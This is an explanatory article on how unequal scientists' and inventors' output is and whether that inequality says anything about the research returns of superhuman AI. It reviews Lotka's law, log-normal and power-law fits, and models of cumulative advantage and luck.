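# Unequal productivity among scientists and inventors as evidence about returns to superhuman research ability

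## The argument from unequal human researchers to superhuman research returns

A small share of scientists and inventors accounts for a large share of all papers, citations and patents. Statisticians, sociologists and economists have studied this inequality since the 1920s, mostly to learn how science works and whom to fund. More recently, people have cited it in debates about artificial intelligence, because it is one of the few sources of data on how research changes when the researcher is better. If the best human researchers achieve many times what typical ones do, how much would a researcher better than any human achieve?

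The dispute is about the returns to research ability, meaning how much faster useful results arrive when research ability rises by a given amount while money, equipment and other inputs stay fixed. Research ability here means a person's lasting capacity to produce valuable research, as distinct from luck, resources and reputation. Nobody observes it directly. People can count individual output, meaning one researcher's papers, citations or patents, and much of the disagreement is about how well these counts measure ability.

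### How the question entered the debate about AI

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could in turn build a better one. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated this as a formal argument and identified its most crucial assumption, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The eventual gain depends heavily on this assumption. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the first 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about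 21% above where it began.

Chalmers considered diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, and he answered it partly by pointing to differences between humans. He suggested that the gap in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet seems to make the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance". This is a short version of the argument from unequal researchers, and it has the same weaknesses as the longer ones. Turing is a single case, chosen because of what he achieved, and Konrad Zuse independently finished a programmable computer in Berlin in 1941. The proportionality thesis also concerns only the design of intelligent systems. Whether other sciences would speed up too depends on how closely ability in them correlates with ability in AI design, which Chalmers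 left open.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much additional cognitive work a mind gets back when it invests cognitive work in improving itself. He borrowed the symbol k for this return from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile releases. A chain reaction dies out if k is below one, grows steadily if k is slightly above one, and explodes if k is far above one. As evidence about what raises scientific productivity, he cited the mathematician John von Neumann, who did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person of his era, apparently without a brain even twice the size. Yudkowsky concluded only that something other than brain size can greatly increase scientific productivity.

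He expected an explosion, but he also described a scenario in which the returns to research ability are poor. In that scenario, engineers build a machine at von Neumann's level, but it does much less interesting work than von Neumann did because earlier scientists have already made the easiest discoveries. Millions of copies accomplish only logarithmically more than one, so each tenfold increase in copies adds the same amount.

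The phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It adapts the standard economic idea that adding more of one input helps little when another is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei proposed asking of any task how much being smarter helps, and on what timescale, given that something else may be the scarce input. He named five other factors that can limit progress: the speed of the outside world (cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments must be done in sequence), missing data, the intrinsic unpredictability of some systems, human constraints such as the law on clinical trials, and the laws of physics.

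Even with these limits, he guessed that AI could speed up major biological discoveries at least tenfold, and so achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10. He based this partly on inequality among researchers. He estimated that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, comparable in importance to the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A tiny number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggested to him skill rather than random search. Many of the discoveries also came late. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. The delays are better evidence than the repeated successes, because they suggest that a sharper researcher could have made the discoveries sooner. Repeated success could reflect skill, but it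 could equally reflect a first success that gave a laboratory its pick of students and grants.

More recent writers argue for similarly large effects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which Will MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI that can speed up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years.

### Six steps from human inequality to superhuman returns

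Written out in full, the inference runs as follows.

1. Individual output is heavy-tailed, so that a few researchers produce a large share of the total. Counts of papers, citations and patents test this directly, although none of them is a unit of scientific value.

2. The spread reflects lasting research ability. Luck could also produce it, and so could cumulative advantage, the process by which early success brings resources and attention that produce further success.

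3. The ability is of a kind that AI can have more of. Quick reasoning and wide reading qualify easily. A gift for coaxing results out of delicate apparatus, or for talking funders into a ten-year project, may not. Chalmers warned that general intelligence may go along with particular capacities in humans and still fail to do so in artificial systems.

4. The contributions would not soon have come from someone else. A researcher's counterfactual contribution is what would have been missing, or later, had that person not done the work. Someone who beats a rival to a result by a month may collect all the citations and has moved the science forward by a month.

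5. The relation between ability and results continues beyond the human range. If waiting for cells to grow already sets the pace for the best human biologists, a better biologist in the same laboratory will hardly be faster.

6. The gain outpaces the rising difficulty of new ideas. Economists find that research productivity, the growth in technology obtained per unit of research effort, has been falling. A superhuman researcher would get through the easier problems sooner and would then face the harder ones.

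A weak step in the argument usually shrinks the conclusion without overturning it. If half of a famous scientist's lead over colleagues is luck, the other half remains. Inequality among human researchers is evidence about the value of better researchers, not of more or faster ones. Chalmers drew a similar distinction when he stipulated that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. Someone could therefore reject the inference from human inequality and still expect AI to transform research through quantity. In Amodei's scenario, millions of copies of a model each work at 10 to 100 times human speed, which would provide a vast amount of research labour even if no copy were better than a competent human scientist.

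### Heavy tails, log-normals and power laws

Adult heights follow a bell curve, with most cases near the average and very few far from it. Mark Newman noted in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (2004) that the tallest man on record, at 272 cm, was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. Spread is usually measured in standard deviations (SDs). On a bell curve, about two thirds of cases lie within one SD of the average, and about one in 44 lies more than two SDs above it. If researchers' output followed a bell curve with an SD of a fifth of the average, the most productive 1% would produce about 1.5% of the total, so losing them would barely reduce it.

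A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough that a few cases make up a large share of the total. City populations are an example: Newman compared New York, with 8 million people, to a Virginia town of 52, a ratio of more than 150,000. In *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), a review of research on job performance and expert achievement, Max Daniel and Todd found that the top 1% accounted for from 4% to over 80% of the total in the heavy-tailed domains they examined. They advised asking how heavy a tail is, not just whether it is heavy.

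Two heavy-tailed distributions are common in work on scientists. One is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so equal steps on the logarithmic scale are equal ratios on the ordinary one. A log-normal distribution arises when many independent factors multiply. For example, a researcher who is twice as good as a colleague at choosing problems, solving them and writing them up may produce eight times as much.

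In a power law, the share of cases above x falls as a fixed power of x. If the power is 2, doubling the threshold leaves a quarter as many cases above it, whether the threshold goes from 10 papers to 20 or from 500 to 1,000. On a log-normal curve, the same doubling removes a larger fraction as the threshold rises, so the far tail is thinner. Newman's examples of power laws include the number of papers scientists write and the number of citations papers receive. But Daniel and Todd pointed out that a power law can seldom be told apart from a log-normal in data, and they advised against trusting the reported shapes beyond the range of the data.

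### What one standard deviation is worth

Suppose that researchers' output is log-normal, and let σ be the standard deviation (SD) of its natural logarithm. A researcher z SDs above the median on the log scale then produces e^(σz) times the median output. The top 1% of researchers are those more than 2.33 SDs above the median on that scale, and their share of total output is Φ(σ − 2.33), where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below x. If σ is 1.5, their share is Φ(−0.83), or about 20%.

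| SD of the logarithm of output | One SD multiplies output by | Output at the edge of the top 1%, relative to the median | Share of total output from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 10 times | 9% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 33 times | 20% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 105 times | 37% |

The SD in the table is an SD of the logarithm of output, so the second column does not give the value of one SD of ability. Output also varies with effort, health, the field's publishing habits, the size of the laboratory and luck in choosing a thesis topic. When independent factors multiply, the squares of their logarithmic SDs add up. If σ were 1.5 and ability accounted for a quarter of that sum, ability's own logarithmic SD would be 0.75, and one SD of ability would multiply output by 2.1. An AI three SDs more able than some human scientist would then do about 9.5 times the work. Attributing all the variation to ability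 would instead give 4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5, or about 90 times.

The distinction between output measured after the fact and differences predictable beforehand matters for the same reason. Lottery winnings are extremely unequal even though every ticket is worth the same before the draw. Daniel and Todd, whose review centres on this distinction, concluded that in science even the predictable differences are heavy-tailed, since past citations predict future citations and awards. This rules out a pure lottery but does not isolate ability, because a scientist with many past citations also has a reputation and probably a well-equipped laboratory, which also help predict citations and awards over the next decade. Daniel and Todd finished the review a little less confident than before that very heavy-tailed predictable differences are widespread, and they judged many of the common arguments for them too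 hasty.

Intelligence also lacks a natural unit. An IQ score reports a person's rank among other people, converted to a scale with an average of 100 and an SD of 15. The conversion gives no reason to think that the step from 145 to 160 is as large, in any sense that matters to research, as the step from 100 to 115, and there is no population of superhuman researchers in which to rank an AI. Chalmers acknowledged that if his own argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He responded by restricting the argument to measures that fit ordinary intuitions about intelligence, but this does little to help anyone who wants a number. Forecasters who extend the human range to AI still have to choose a unit, and that choice can affect the forecast as much as the data do.

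The shape of the distribution's tail is another source of uncertainty. The top 1% of researchers produce 9% of total output under a log-normal distribution with σ = 1 and 10% under a power law with a tail exponent of 2, so a study of a few hundred scientists could hardly distinguish the two. But the one-in-a-million researcher produces about 116 times the median under the log-normal and about 700 times under the power law. Both figures describe very rare humans. The fitted curve can't be used to estimate the output of a researcher outside the human range without a further assumption about how ability turns into results.

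## How unequal scientific and inventive output is

Output is unequal in every group of scientists that researchers have counted, so the first step of the inference holds in its broad form. But the share produced by the top 1% varies several-fold depending on who is in the group and what is counted.

### Lotka's chemists and physicists

The statistician Alfred Lotka wanted to know how much "men of different calibre" contribute to the progress of science. In *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, Lotka (1926) counted the entries for 6,891 authors, all those whose names began with A or B, in the 1907 to 1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, which covered nearly all current chemistry. He credited joint papers only to the senior author. For physics he used a more selective source, Felix Auerbach's historical tables, which listed only outstanding contributions up to 1900 and contained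 1,325 names.

Lotka plotted the number of people with one contribution, two contributions and so on, with both axes on logarithmic scales. The points lay close to a straight line, with a slope of 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists. He rounded both to 2 and stated an inverse-square law: for every 100 people with one contribution, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. The law implies that 6/π², or 60.8%, of people have a single contribution, because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6. The actual figures were 57.9% for the chemists and 59.2% for the physicists.

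The 6,891 chemists in Lotka's table had 22,939 entries between them. The top 1%, 69 people, had about 16% of these, nearly as many as the 3,991 people with one entry each. The top 10% had a little over half. Many of the one-entry authors may have published more before 1907 or after 1916, so the figures exaggerate the inequality of whole careers.

Lotka's exponent describes the number of people with exactly n papers. The share with at least n papers falls more slowly, with an exponent smaller by one, so a Lotka exponent of 2 is a tail exponent of 1 in the sense used earlier. This tail is so heavy that if it continued without limit, the average number of papers per author would be infinite. The top 1%'s share of papers therefore depends entirely on where the tail stops.

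### Shockley's laboratories

Three decades later William Shockley, who had shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, compared people who worked in the same institutions. According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Science*, he became curious about differences between his colleagues while managing a research group at Bell Laboratories. He collected publication records from national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven, and counted patents at several large institutions. In a 1957 paper he reported that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others, and that the logarithm of the publication rate followed a bell curve. He explained this log-normal distribution by supposing that a researcher's output is the product of several separate skills.

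His samples were small. The Los Alamos sample, replotted in Zener (1968), *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, consisted of 161 men who published 258 papers in four years. More than a third published nothing, and a log-normal curve cannot include them because zero has no logarithm. Zener showed that a different curve fitted about as well. It describes the product of three independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from zero up to a maximum. The product therefore cannot exceed eight times its average, a limit of about 13 papers in four years for Los Alamos.

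If Shockley's log-normal curve is right, someone far more productive than the best man at Los Alamos would be rare but possible. Zener's curve has a ceiling that makes this impossible. Data on 161 people can't show which curve is right.

### Half a million researchers

*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) used far more data, with 198 samples covering 633,263 people, of whom 490,185 were researchers and the rest entertainers, politicians and athletes. O'Boyle and Aguinis wanted to overturn the assumption, common in personnel psychology, that job performance follows a bell curve. For each of 54 academic fields, they took the five journals with the highest impact factors and counted the articles each author published in them between January 2000 and June 2009.

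In all 54 fields, a power law fitted better than a bell curve. In agriculture, for example, a bell curve would put about 35 of the 25,006 authors above 9.5 articles, but 460 had ten or more. Across the fields, the measure of misfit averaged 24 thousand for the power law and 44 trillion for the bell curve.

This is good evidence against the bell curve but poor evidence for a power law, because O'Boyle and Aguinis tested no third shape, and a log-normal might have fit better than both. Their measure of misfit, chi-squared, divides by the number of people a curve predicts in each range. A bell curve predicts almost nobody with 20 articles, so a single such author can add billions to the score. A curve that accurately described the data would score roughly the number of ranges, which is a few dozen at most because counts seldom pass 20, so the power law's score of 24 thousand is also a bad fit.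 The bell curve was also unlikely to fit because the sample left out everyone with no articles in those journals, and most of the rest had one or two. Daniel and Todd gave little weight to this line of work because they doubted its statistical methods.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis's examples include the career points of 3,932 professional basketball players, but points per minute on court have a thin-tailed distribution, according to research that Daniel and Todd cite. Career totals also depend on how long a player's career lasts and how much the coach uses him. A scientist's lifetime count of papers also depends on staying employed and funded, and nobody records an equivalent of minutes on court for scientists.

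*Productivity of a Scientist* reports that a log-normal curve fits the output of more than 3 million authors in a database of scientific and technical literature from 1969 to 2004. It also reports that fewer than 1% of the more than 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011 had a paper every year, but this core published 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of those with over 1,000 citations. Most of these papers had several authors, so the core did not necessarily do 41.7% of the work.

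### Scientists compared with cooks and mail carriers

Daniel and Todd's range for the top 1%'s share runs from 4% to over 80%, but the upper end comes from start-up founders. The figures they collected for scientists run from 4% to 26%. For ordinary jobs they relied on a large meta-analysis by John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch (1990), which found that output in low- and medium-complexity jobs follows a bell curve.

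| Group and measure | Output at the edge of the top 1%, relative to the median | Share of total from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Low-complexity jobs, such as mail carrier | 1.4 times | 1.5% |
| Medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | 1.7 times | 1.8% |
| Physicists with long careers, papers | 3.8 times | 4.0% |
| Physicists with long careers, citations | 7.5 times | 7.2% |
| Authors in *Nature*, papers divided among co-authors | 9.5 times | 14% |
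| Authors in *Nature*, citations divided among co-authors | 16 times | 26% |
| Lotka's physicists, outstanding contributions | 22 times | 11% |
| Lotka's chemists, index entries over ten years | 31 times | 16% |

The shares for ordinary jobs in this table differ from the published ones. Daniel and Todd gave 3.0% and 3.7%, which 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* repeats as 3–4%. Both figures appear to be twice the correct value. Daniel and Todd also reported that the SD of output in these jobs is 19% and 32% of the average, and on a bell curve with that spread the top 1% produce 1.5% and 1.8% of the total. They used the 3.7% figure to argue that cooks and scientists differ only modestly on this measure. With the corrected figure, the top 1% of the physicists have more than twice the share of the top 1% of cooks.

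The physicists' figures are low partly because the sample excludes the short careers that make Lotka's counts so unequal. The 2,887 people in it all published for at least 20 years, wrote at least ten papers and never went more than five years without one. The SD of the logarithm of their output is about 0.58 for papers and 0.87 for citations, so each extra SD multiplies papers by 1.8 and citations by 2.4. A forecast based on these physicists will therefore give a much smaller return to each step up the human range than one based on everyone who ever published, even before adjusting for luck and resources.

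The *Nature* figures come from data that Petersen, Wang and Stanley (2009) collected for *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time and discipline*. They divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors, and its citations by the average for papers in the same journal and year, so that older papers had no advantage. The top-1% shares that Daniel and Todd derived apply to an already select group, which for papers is the roughly 8% of *Nature* authors with the equivalent of at least one article written alone. Both the physicists' and the *Nature* shares come from fitted curves, so their accuracy depends on the curves being right.

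*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimates how much output researchers get from given inputs, which is meant to remove the effect of differences in resources. It finds a power law among both the top 20% and the top 1%, with tail exponents of about 2 to 3. With these exponents, doubling the productivity threshold leaves between a quarter and an eighth as many researchers above it, compared with half under Lotka's law. The tail is therefore still heavy after this adjustment, but much thinner than in the raw counts.

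### Inventors and the value of inventions

Counts of patents per inventor are scarcer. *Patent Bibliometrics* (Narin, 1994) described the inventors of semiconductor patents at four companies. At Xerox, over eight years, 119 inventors received one patent, 16 received two, ten received three, and one received 18. Lotka's law predicts about 30 inventors with two patents and 13 with three, so the Xerox counts fall faster at first. Narin thought that the distribution for patents might in general be somewhat steeper than the one for papers. He still found output concentrated in a few inventors at all four companies.

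Larger data sets usually count patents by applicant. *Power Law Distributions of Patents as Indicators of Innovation* (2012) reports power laws in many OECD countries, with exponents from 1.66 in Japan to 2.37 in Poland, in Lotka's convention. But applicants are often companies, and company sizes are also heavy-tailed. A firm with 10,000 engineers will have more patents than one with ten, even if all the engineers are equally good.

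The value of inventions is distributed more unequally than the number of inventions per inventor. *Technology policy for a world of skew-distributed outcomes* (F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff, 2000) examined eight datasets on the returns from inventions and innovations by companies and universities. The top 10% of inventions and innovations earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns. However, these are differences between inventions, and good and bad luck tends to average out for an inventor with twenty patents. Returns also depend on the size of the market and the company selling the invention, so they are a poor guide to the inventor's skill.

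Citations from later patents are a rougher measure of value. *Topology and Evolution of Technology Innovation Networks* notes that researchers also had not agreed whether these citations follow a log-normal distribution or a power law, and fits a curve that behaves like a power law only for patents with many citations.

### Telling a power law from a log-normal

For decades researchers identified power laws as Lotka did, by drawing a straight line through points on logarithmic axes. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* warns that this method can produce large errors. In the far tail a point may represent a single person, yet it affects the fit as much as a point that represents thousands. Lotka avoided the problem by fitting his line only to chemists with 30 entries or fewer, which left out the most productive 1%.

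Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, proposed a more reliable method. It has four steps.

1. Estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. Suppose n researchers have outputs x₁ to xₙ, all above some minimum m. For a continuous quantity, the best estimate of the tail exponent is n divided by the sum of ln(xᵢ/m), so the further people lie above the minimum on average, the smaller the exponent and the heavier the tail.

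2. Choose the minimum. Few quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so the analyst repeats the first step for every possible minimum and keeps the one where the curve lies closest to the data. The test of closeness is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the fraction of cases that the curve puts below any given value and the fraction actually there.

3. Check whether a power law is plausible at all. A computer draws many artificial samples from the fitted law and fits each in the same way. If the artificial samples almost never lie as far from their curves as the real data do, the analyst rejects the power law.

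4. Compare the rivals. The analyst fits a log-normal to the same cases, calculates how probable the data are under each curve, and tests whether the ratio is further from one than chance would explain.

The last step often fails to distinguish a power law from a log-normal. On logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line and a log-normal is a parabola, but a wide parabola looks straight over a short stretch. For example, if the SD of the natural logarithm of output is 1.5, a log-normal has a slope of 2.0 at ten times the median, which matches Lotka's law, and 3.0 at 100 times the median. Only about 6% of researchers lie above the first point and 0.1% above the second. A sample of 1,000 would therefore have about 60 people above the first and one above the second, leaving almost nobody in the region where the bend would show. *Economic returns of research* cites a demonstration that wide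 log-normals can look like power laws over quite a large range.

The choice of distribution can greatly change the predicted number of highly prolific authors. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, refitted the data on all 6,891 of Lotka's chemists with a pure power law and with one that has an exponential cutoff. The cutoff multiplies the predicted number of authors with n entries by a factor that shrinks steadily as n grows. This hardly changes the predicted number with a few entries but reduces the number with 100 by more than four fifths. The version with the cutoff fitted significantly better, though Smolinsky cautioned that in a sample this large even small discrepancies produce impressive test results.

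The discrepancy is large in the tail. The pure power law predicts that about 50 of the chemists would have 100 or more entries. The version with the cutoff predicts about five, and the table contains four. Lotka had the opposite impression, that very productive people were somewhat more common than his law predicted. For a million chemists, the pure law predicts nearly 800 with at least 1,000 entries in ten years, and the version with the cutoff predicts none. Yet the two curves always differ by less than three percentage points in the share of authors they place at or below a given number of entries.

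Recent data also provide some evidence against a pure power law, though it is not decisive. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) compares several curves for researchers' total publications and finds that a log-normal fits best. A power law that starts above a minimum fits almost as well, differing from the data by at most 1.8 percentage points. According to the 80,000 Hours summary, too, log-normals usually fit better, if anything does. The thinner-tailed curves are therefore the safer starting point for a forecast, and these counts give little support to a forecast that needs a pure power law to hold beyond the most productive humans.

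### What the counts leave out

Most papers have several authors, so counting a joint paper in full for each author counts the same work several times. The mathematician Paul Erdős published 1,475 papers but had 511 co-authors. *Productivity of a Scientist* reports that the number of papers per scientist per year stayed near two for most of the twentieth century and had risen to about 2.5 by 2015, and attributes the rise to scientists co-authoring more papers. Dividing credit equally, as Petersen and colleagues did, removes the double counting but gives the person who had the idea the same share as the person who ran the samples.

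Publication counts are also a problem for heads of laboratories, because they measure the output of a group rather than the research ability of its head. The most prolific chemist in Lotka's table, Emil Abderhalden, had 346 entries in ten years, or one every eleven days. Lotka suggested setting such figures apart because one unassisted person did not produce them. Technicians can also collect long lists of papers, in some fields more than a hundred, for which colleagues would give someone else the intellectual credit.

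Databases also misidentify authors. Two chemists called J. Wang may appear as one very productive author, which lengthens the tail, while a scientist who changes surname appears as two less productive ones. Publishing customs also differ between fields. Over five years the average member of an American history department published 1.2 articles and the average chemist 10.5, partly because historians write books. Pooling the two fields makes researchers look more unequal than they are within either one. Citation counts are also distorted because authors tend to cite papers that others already cite. This form of cumulative advantage can make citations heavy-tailed even where ability is not.

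These errors mostly exaggerate the inequality. But counting papers instead of discoveries can hide some of it, because a minor note counts as much as the structure of DNA. Researchers can also raise their totals by splitting one result into several papers. In the 1950s, Wayne Dennis studied 71 members of the US National Academy of Sciences, along with eminent Europeans, and found that highly productive scientists had almost always become eminent. However, *Productivity of a Scientist* concludes that most productive scientists make no lasting contribution, and that the number of papers they publish predicts their importance less well than other measures do.

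Auerbach's tables of physics come closer than the other sources to counting discoveries. Thirteen people, the top 1% of those listed, account for about 11% of the entries. That is less concentrated than the output of Lotka's chemists, but the tables omit physicists who never made an outstanding contribution. If everyone who had ever worked in physics were included, those thirteen would be much less than 1% of the total, so the top 1% would account for more than 11% of the entries. The tables also rest on one historian's judgement of what was outstanding, which may have favoured people who were already famous.

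## Whether ability, luck or accumulated advantage produces the spread

Knowing the exact shape of the productivity distribution would not explain why researchers are so unequal, because several processes produce nearly the same heavy-tailed curve. These processes imply very different returns to research ability. In one, a moderate advantage in each of several skills multiplies output by 26, while in another, people of identical ability end up about as unequal as Lotka's chemists.

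### Output as a product of skills

Shockley explained the log-normal distribution in his laboratories by splitting research into eight steps. The Dynamic Ecology blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers* lists them: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognizing a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal asks for. A researcher has to succeed at all eight to publish, so the rate of publication is proportional to the product of the chances of success at each. Someone who is 50% better than average at every step publishes about 26 times (1.5⁸) as much as the average researcher.

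In the model, moderate differences in each skill can produce enormous differences in output. But the large return requires being better at every step. A researcher who is 50% better at only one step publishes 1.5 times as much, and one who never finishes a manuscript publishes nothing, however good they are at the other steps.

A chance of success also can't exceed 100%, which limits output. A perfect researcher publishes 256 times as much as the average researcher if the average chance of success at each of the eight steps is 50%, but only six times as much if it is 80%.

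Zener's capped factors impose a limit of this kind. The average of each factor is half its maximum, so with n factors the best possible researcher produces 2ⁿ times the average. Zener thought the three factors behind the Los Alamos data were curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour.

*Statistical Theories of Success* (Zener, 1970) applied the same model to Lotka's chemists. Zener counted only additional entries, because everyone in Lotka's table had at least one by definition. The average was 2.32 and the highest was 345, or 149 times the average. Seven factors allow at most 128 times the average, so he needed eight, which allow 256. The curve fitted the whole range better than a power law or a log-normal. It implies a ceiling of about 600 additional entries in ten years, which is only 1.7 times the highest count in the table.

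Zener attributed three of the eight factors to the person and four to the surroundings, such as time, facilities, technical help and stimulating colleagues. The eighth was how much of a chemist's field *Chemical Abstracts* covered. If he was right, someone with the highest possible values of the three personal factors, but average luck with the other five, would produce eight times the average. However, this division is largely guesswork, because Zener chose the number of factors to match the highest output in the data and only then decided what they were.

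Whether a ceiling would limit a superhuman researcher depends on its source. A machine need not share human limits on memory or stamina, but it would share any limit set by the task, since nobody can recognize more than 100% of the worthwhile results. Both kinds of limit fit the data on human output equally well. The height of the ceiling also depends on the number of factors, and with 20 capped factors it would be about a million times the average.

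*Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on gwern.net, adds that if researchers improve several stages of a process, the remaining stages become a severe bottleneck. This follows if the stages take time, but not from multiplication alone, because in Shockley's model doubling any factor doubles output, whatever the others are. Suppose an AI is ten times better than a human at six of the eight steps and no better at the other two. If the factors multiply, its output is a million times higher. If all eight steps take a human equally long and "ten times better" means ten times faster, its output only triples. Human publication counts do not show which calculation is closer to the truth.

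### How equally able scientists become unequal

Shockley did not consider cumulative advantage. The sociologist Robert Merton named one form of it the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. According to MIT News, the term describes the possibility that work by high-status people gets more attention than equivalent work by lesser-known people.

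A small example shows how strong cumulative advantage can be. Two equally able scientists have one paper each, and a funder awards eight more projects one at a time, each leading to one paper. If the funder tosses a coin for each project, the chance that either scientist gets all eight is below 1%. If each scientist's chance is instead proportional to the papers they already have, the first project is still a coin toss, but its winner then has two papers to the other's one. That gives the winner a two-in-three chance of the next project, then three in four after a second win, and so on. The chance that either scientist gets all eight rises to 22%. Under this rule, a given scientist is equally likely to win any number of projects from zero to eight.

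The economist Herbert Simon turned this idea into a general model in 1955, and the historian of science Derek de Solla Price later developed a version for citations. In Simon's model, papers appear one by one, and each has a fixed probability of being written by a newcomer. Otherwise, the author is someone who has published before, chosen with probability proportional to their number of papers so far. The number of papers per author follows a power law, even though everyone in the model is equally able.

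The model fits Lotka's chemists surprisingly well. They averaged 3.3 entries each, so about 30% of entries belonged to newcomers. From that number alone, the model predicts that 59% of the chemists have exactly one entry, and the true figure was 57.9%. It fits less well in the tail, where it predicts about 12 chemists with 100 or more entries but there were four, and Zener rejected it for this reason. In its simple form, it also predicts that the earliest starters will be the most successful, so it explains less of the difference between scientists of the same age.

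Simon's model weakens the inference from unequal human output to high returns to research ability, but it doesn't show that those returns are low. Everyone in the model has the same ability, so it contains no information about what greater ability would achieve. Ability and accumulated advantage may also both contribute. If slightly better researchers tend to win the first grants and feedback then widens their lead, ability and output will be correlated, but the differences in output will be larger than ability alone would have produced.

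*Inequality and cumulative advantage in science careers* (Petersen and Penner, 2014) found that careers in the most competitive journals show the broad distributions characteristic of cumulative advantage. But output would also be broadly distributed if it depended on the product of several skills, so the shape of the distribution does not show how much cumulative advantage contributes.

### A simulation of talent and luck

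In *Talent vs Luck* (2018), Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda simulated how unequal careers become when talent follows a bell curve and luck is unrelated to talent. Each of 1,000 people started with 10 units of "capital", representing success or wealth, and had a talent score between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.6 and an SD of 0.1. Over 80 half-year steps, 500 events, half lucky and half unlucky, moved at random across a square world. An unlucky event halved the capital of any person it reached. A lucky event doubled it with a probability equal to the person's talent, and otherwise left it unchanged.

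In a typical run, the 20 most successful people ended with 44% of all capital. The richest person had 2,560 units and a talent of 0.61, almost exactly average. The most talented person, at 0.89, finished with less than one unit. Someone with a talent above 0.8 came first in only 3 of 100 runs. Pluchino and colleagues concluded that luck matters more than talent in reaching very high levels of success.

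Luck dominates largely because the rules give it a much wider range than talent. Raising talent from 0.6 to 0.8, or two SDs, increases the expected gain from a lucky event from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 1.8. Talent cannot soften an unlucky event or make a lucky one worth more than a doubling. The number of lucky events per person ranged from none to ten in the typical run, and ten doublings multiply capital about a thousandfold.

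The 3% figure should be compared with the share of simulated people who have a talent above 0.8, which is only about 2.3%. With 10,000 runs, Pluchino and colleagues found that the winners' talent followed a bell curve with an average of 0.667 and an SD of 0.09. About 7% of that curve lies above 0.8, so highly talented people won about three times as often as they would have if everyone had the same chance. Dividing the winners' curve by the curve for the whole population shows how a person's chance of winning changes with talent. It rises until a talent of about 0.95, and at 0.8 it is more than three times that of an average person. Pluchino and colleagues acknowledged that a talented individual has a better chance than an average one, and that average people often win because there are so many of them.

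The simulation still shows that a bell curve of ability can coexist with a power law of success. It also gives an example of low returns to ability. The most talented person in each run, roughly three standard deviations above average, finished with about 63 units on average, against 33 for people of average talent. That is less than a twofold difference, while the richest person over the 100 runs had 40,960 units. Whether real science works this way is an empirical question that the simulation can't settle.

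### The personal factor in career records

Records of whole careers give better evidence, because they show whether the same people succeed repeatedly. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied the 2,887 physicists with long careers described in the previous section, and measured each paper's impact by its citations over ten years.

They first found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in their career. Papers published just after it were cited no more than those published just before. Most physicists still publish their most-cited paper early or in mid-career, but only because they publish most of their papers then.

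Sinatra and colleagues tested whether chance alone could explain physicists' citation records with a model that drew every paper's citations from the same distribution. The model failed because some physicists published highly cited papers much more consistently than it allowed. They then tried a model in which a paper's citations equal Q × p, where Q is fixed for each scientist for life and p is drawn at random for each paper from a distribution common to everyone. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 10.0, 3.3 and 1.5. The model predicts that the most cited of a physicist's 100 papers will have about 30 citations if the physicist's Q is 1.2 and about 250 if it is 10.

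Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q by averaging the logarithms of the citation counts of a scientist's papers and subtracting a constant for the field, so a single famous paper hardly affects it. To test whether Q stays the same over a career, they estimated it separately from the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. For 95% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would explain. Ranking the physicists by Q also identified the Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, and ranking them by number of papers did worst.

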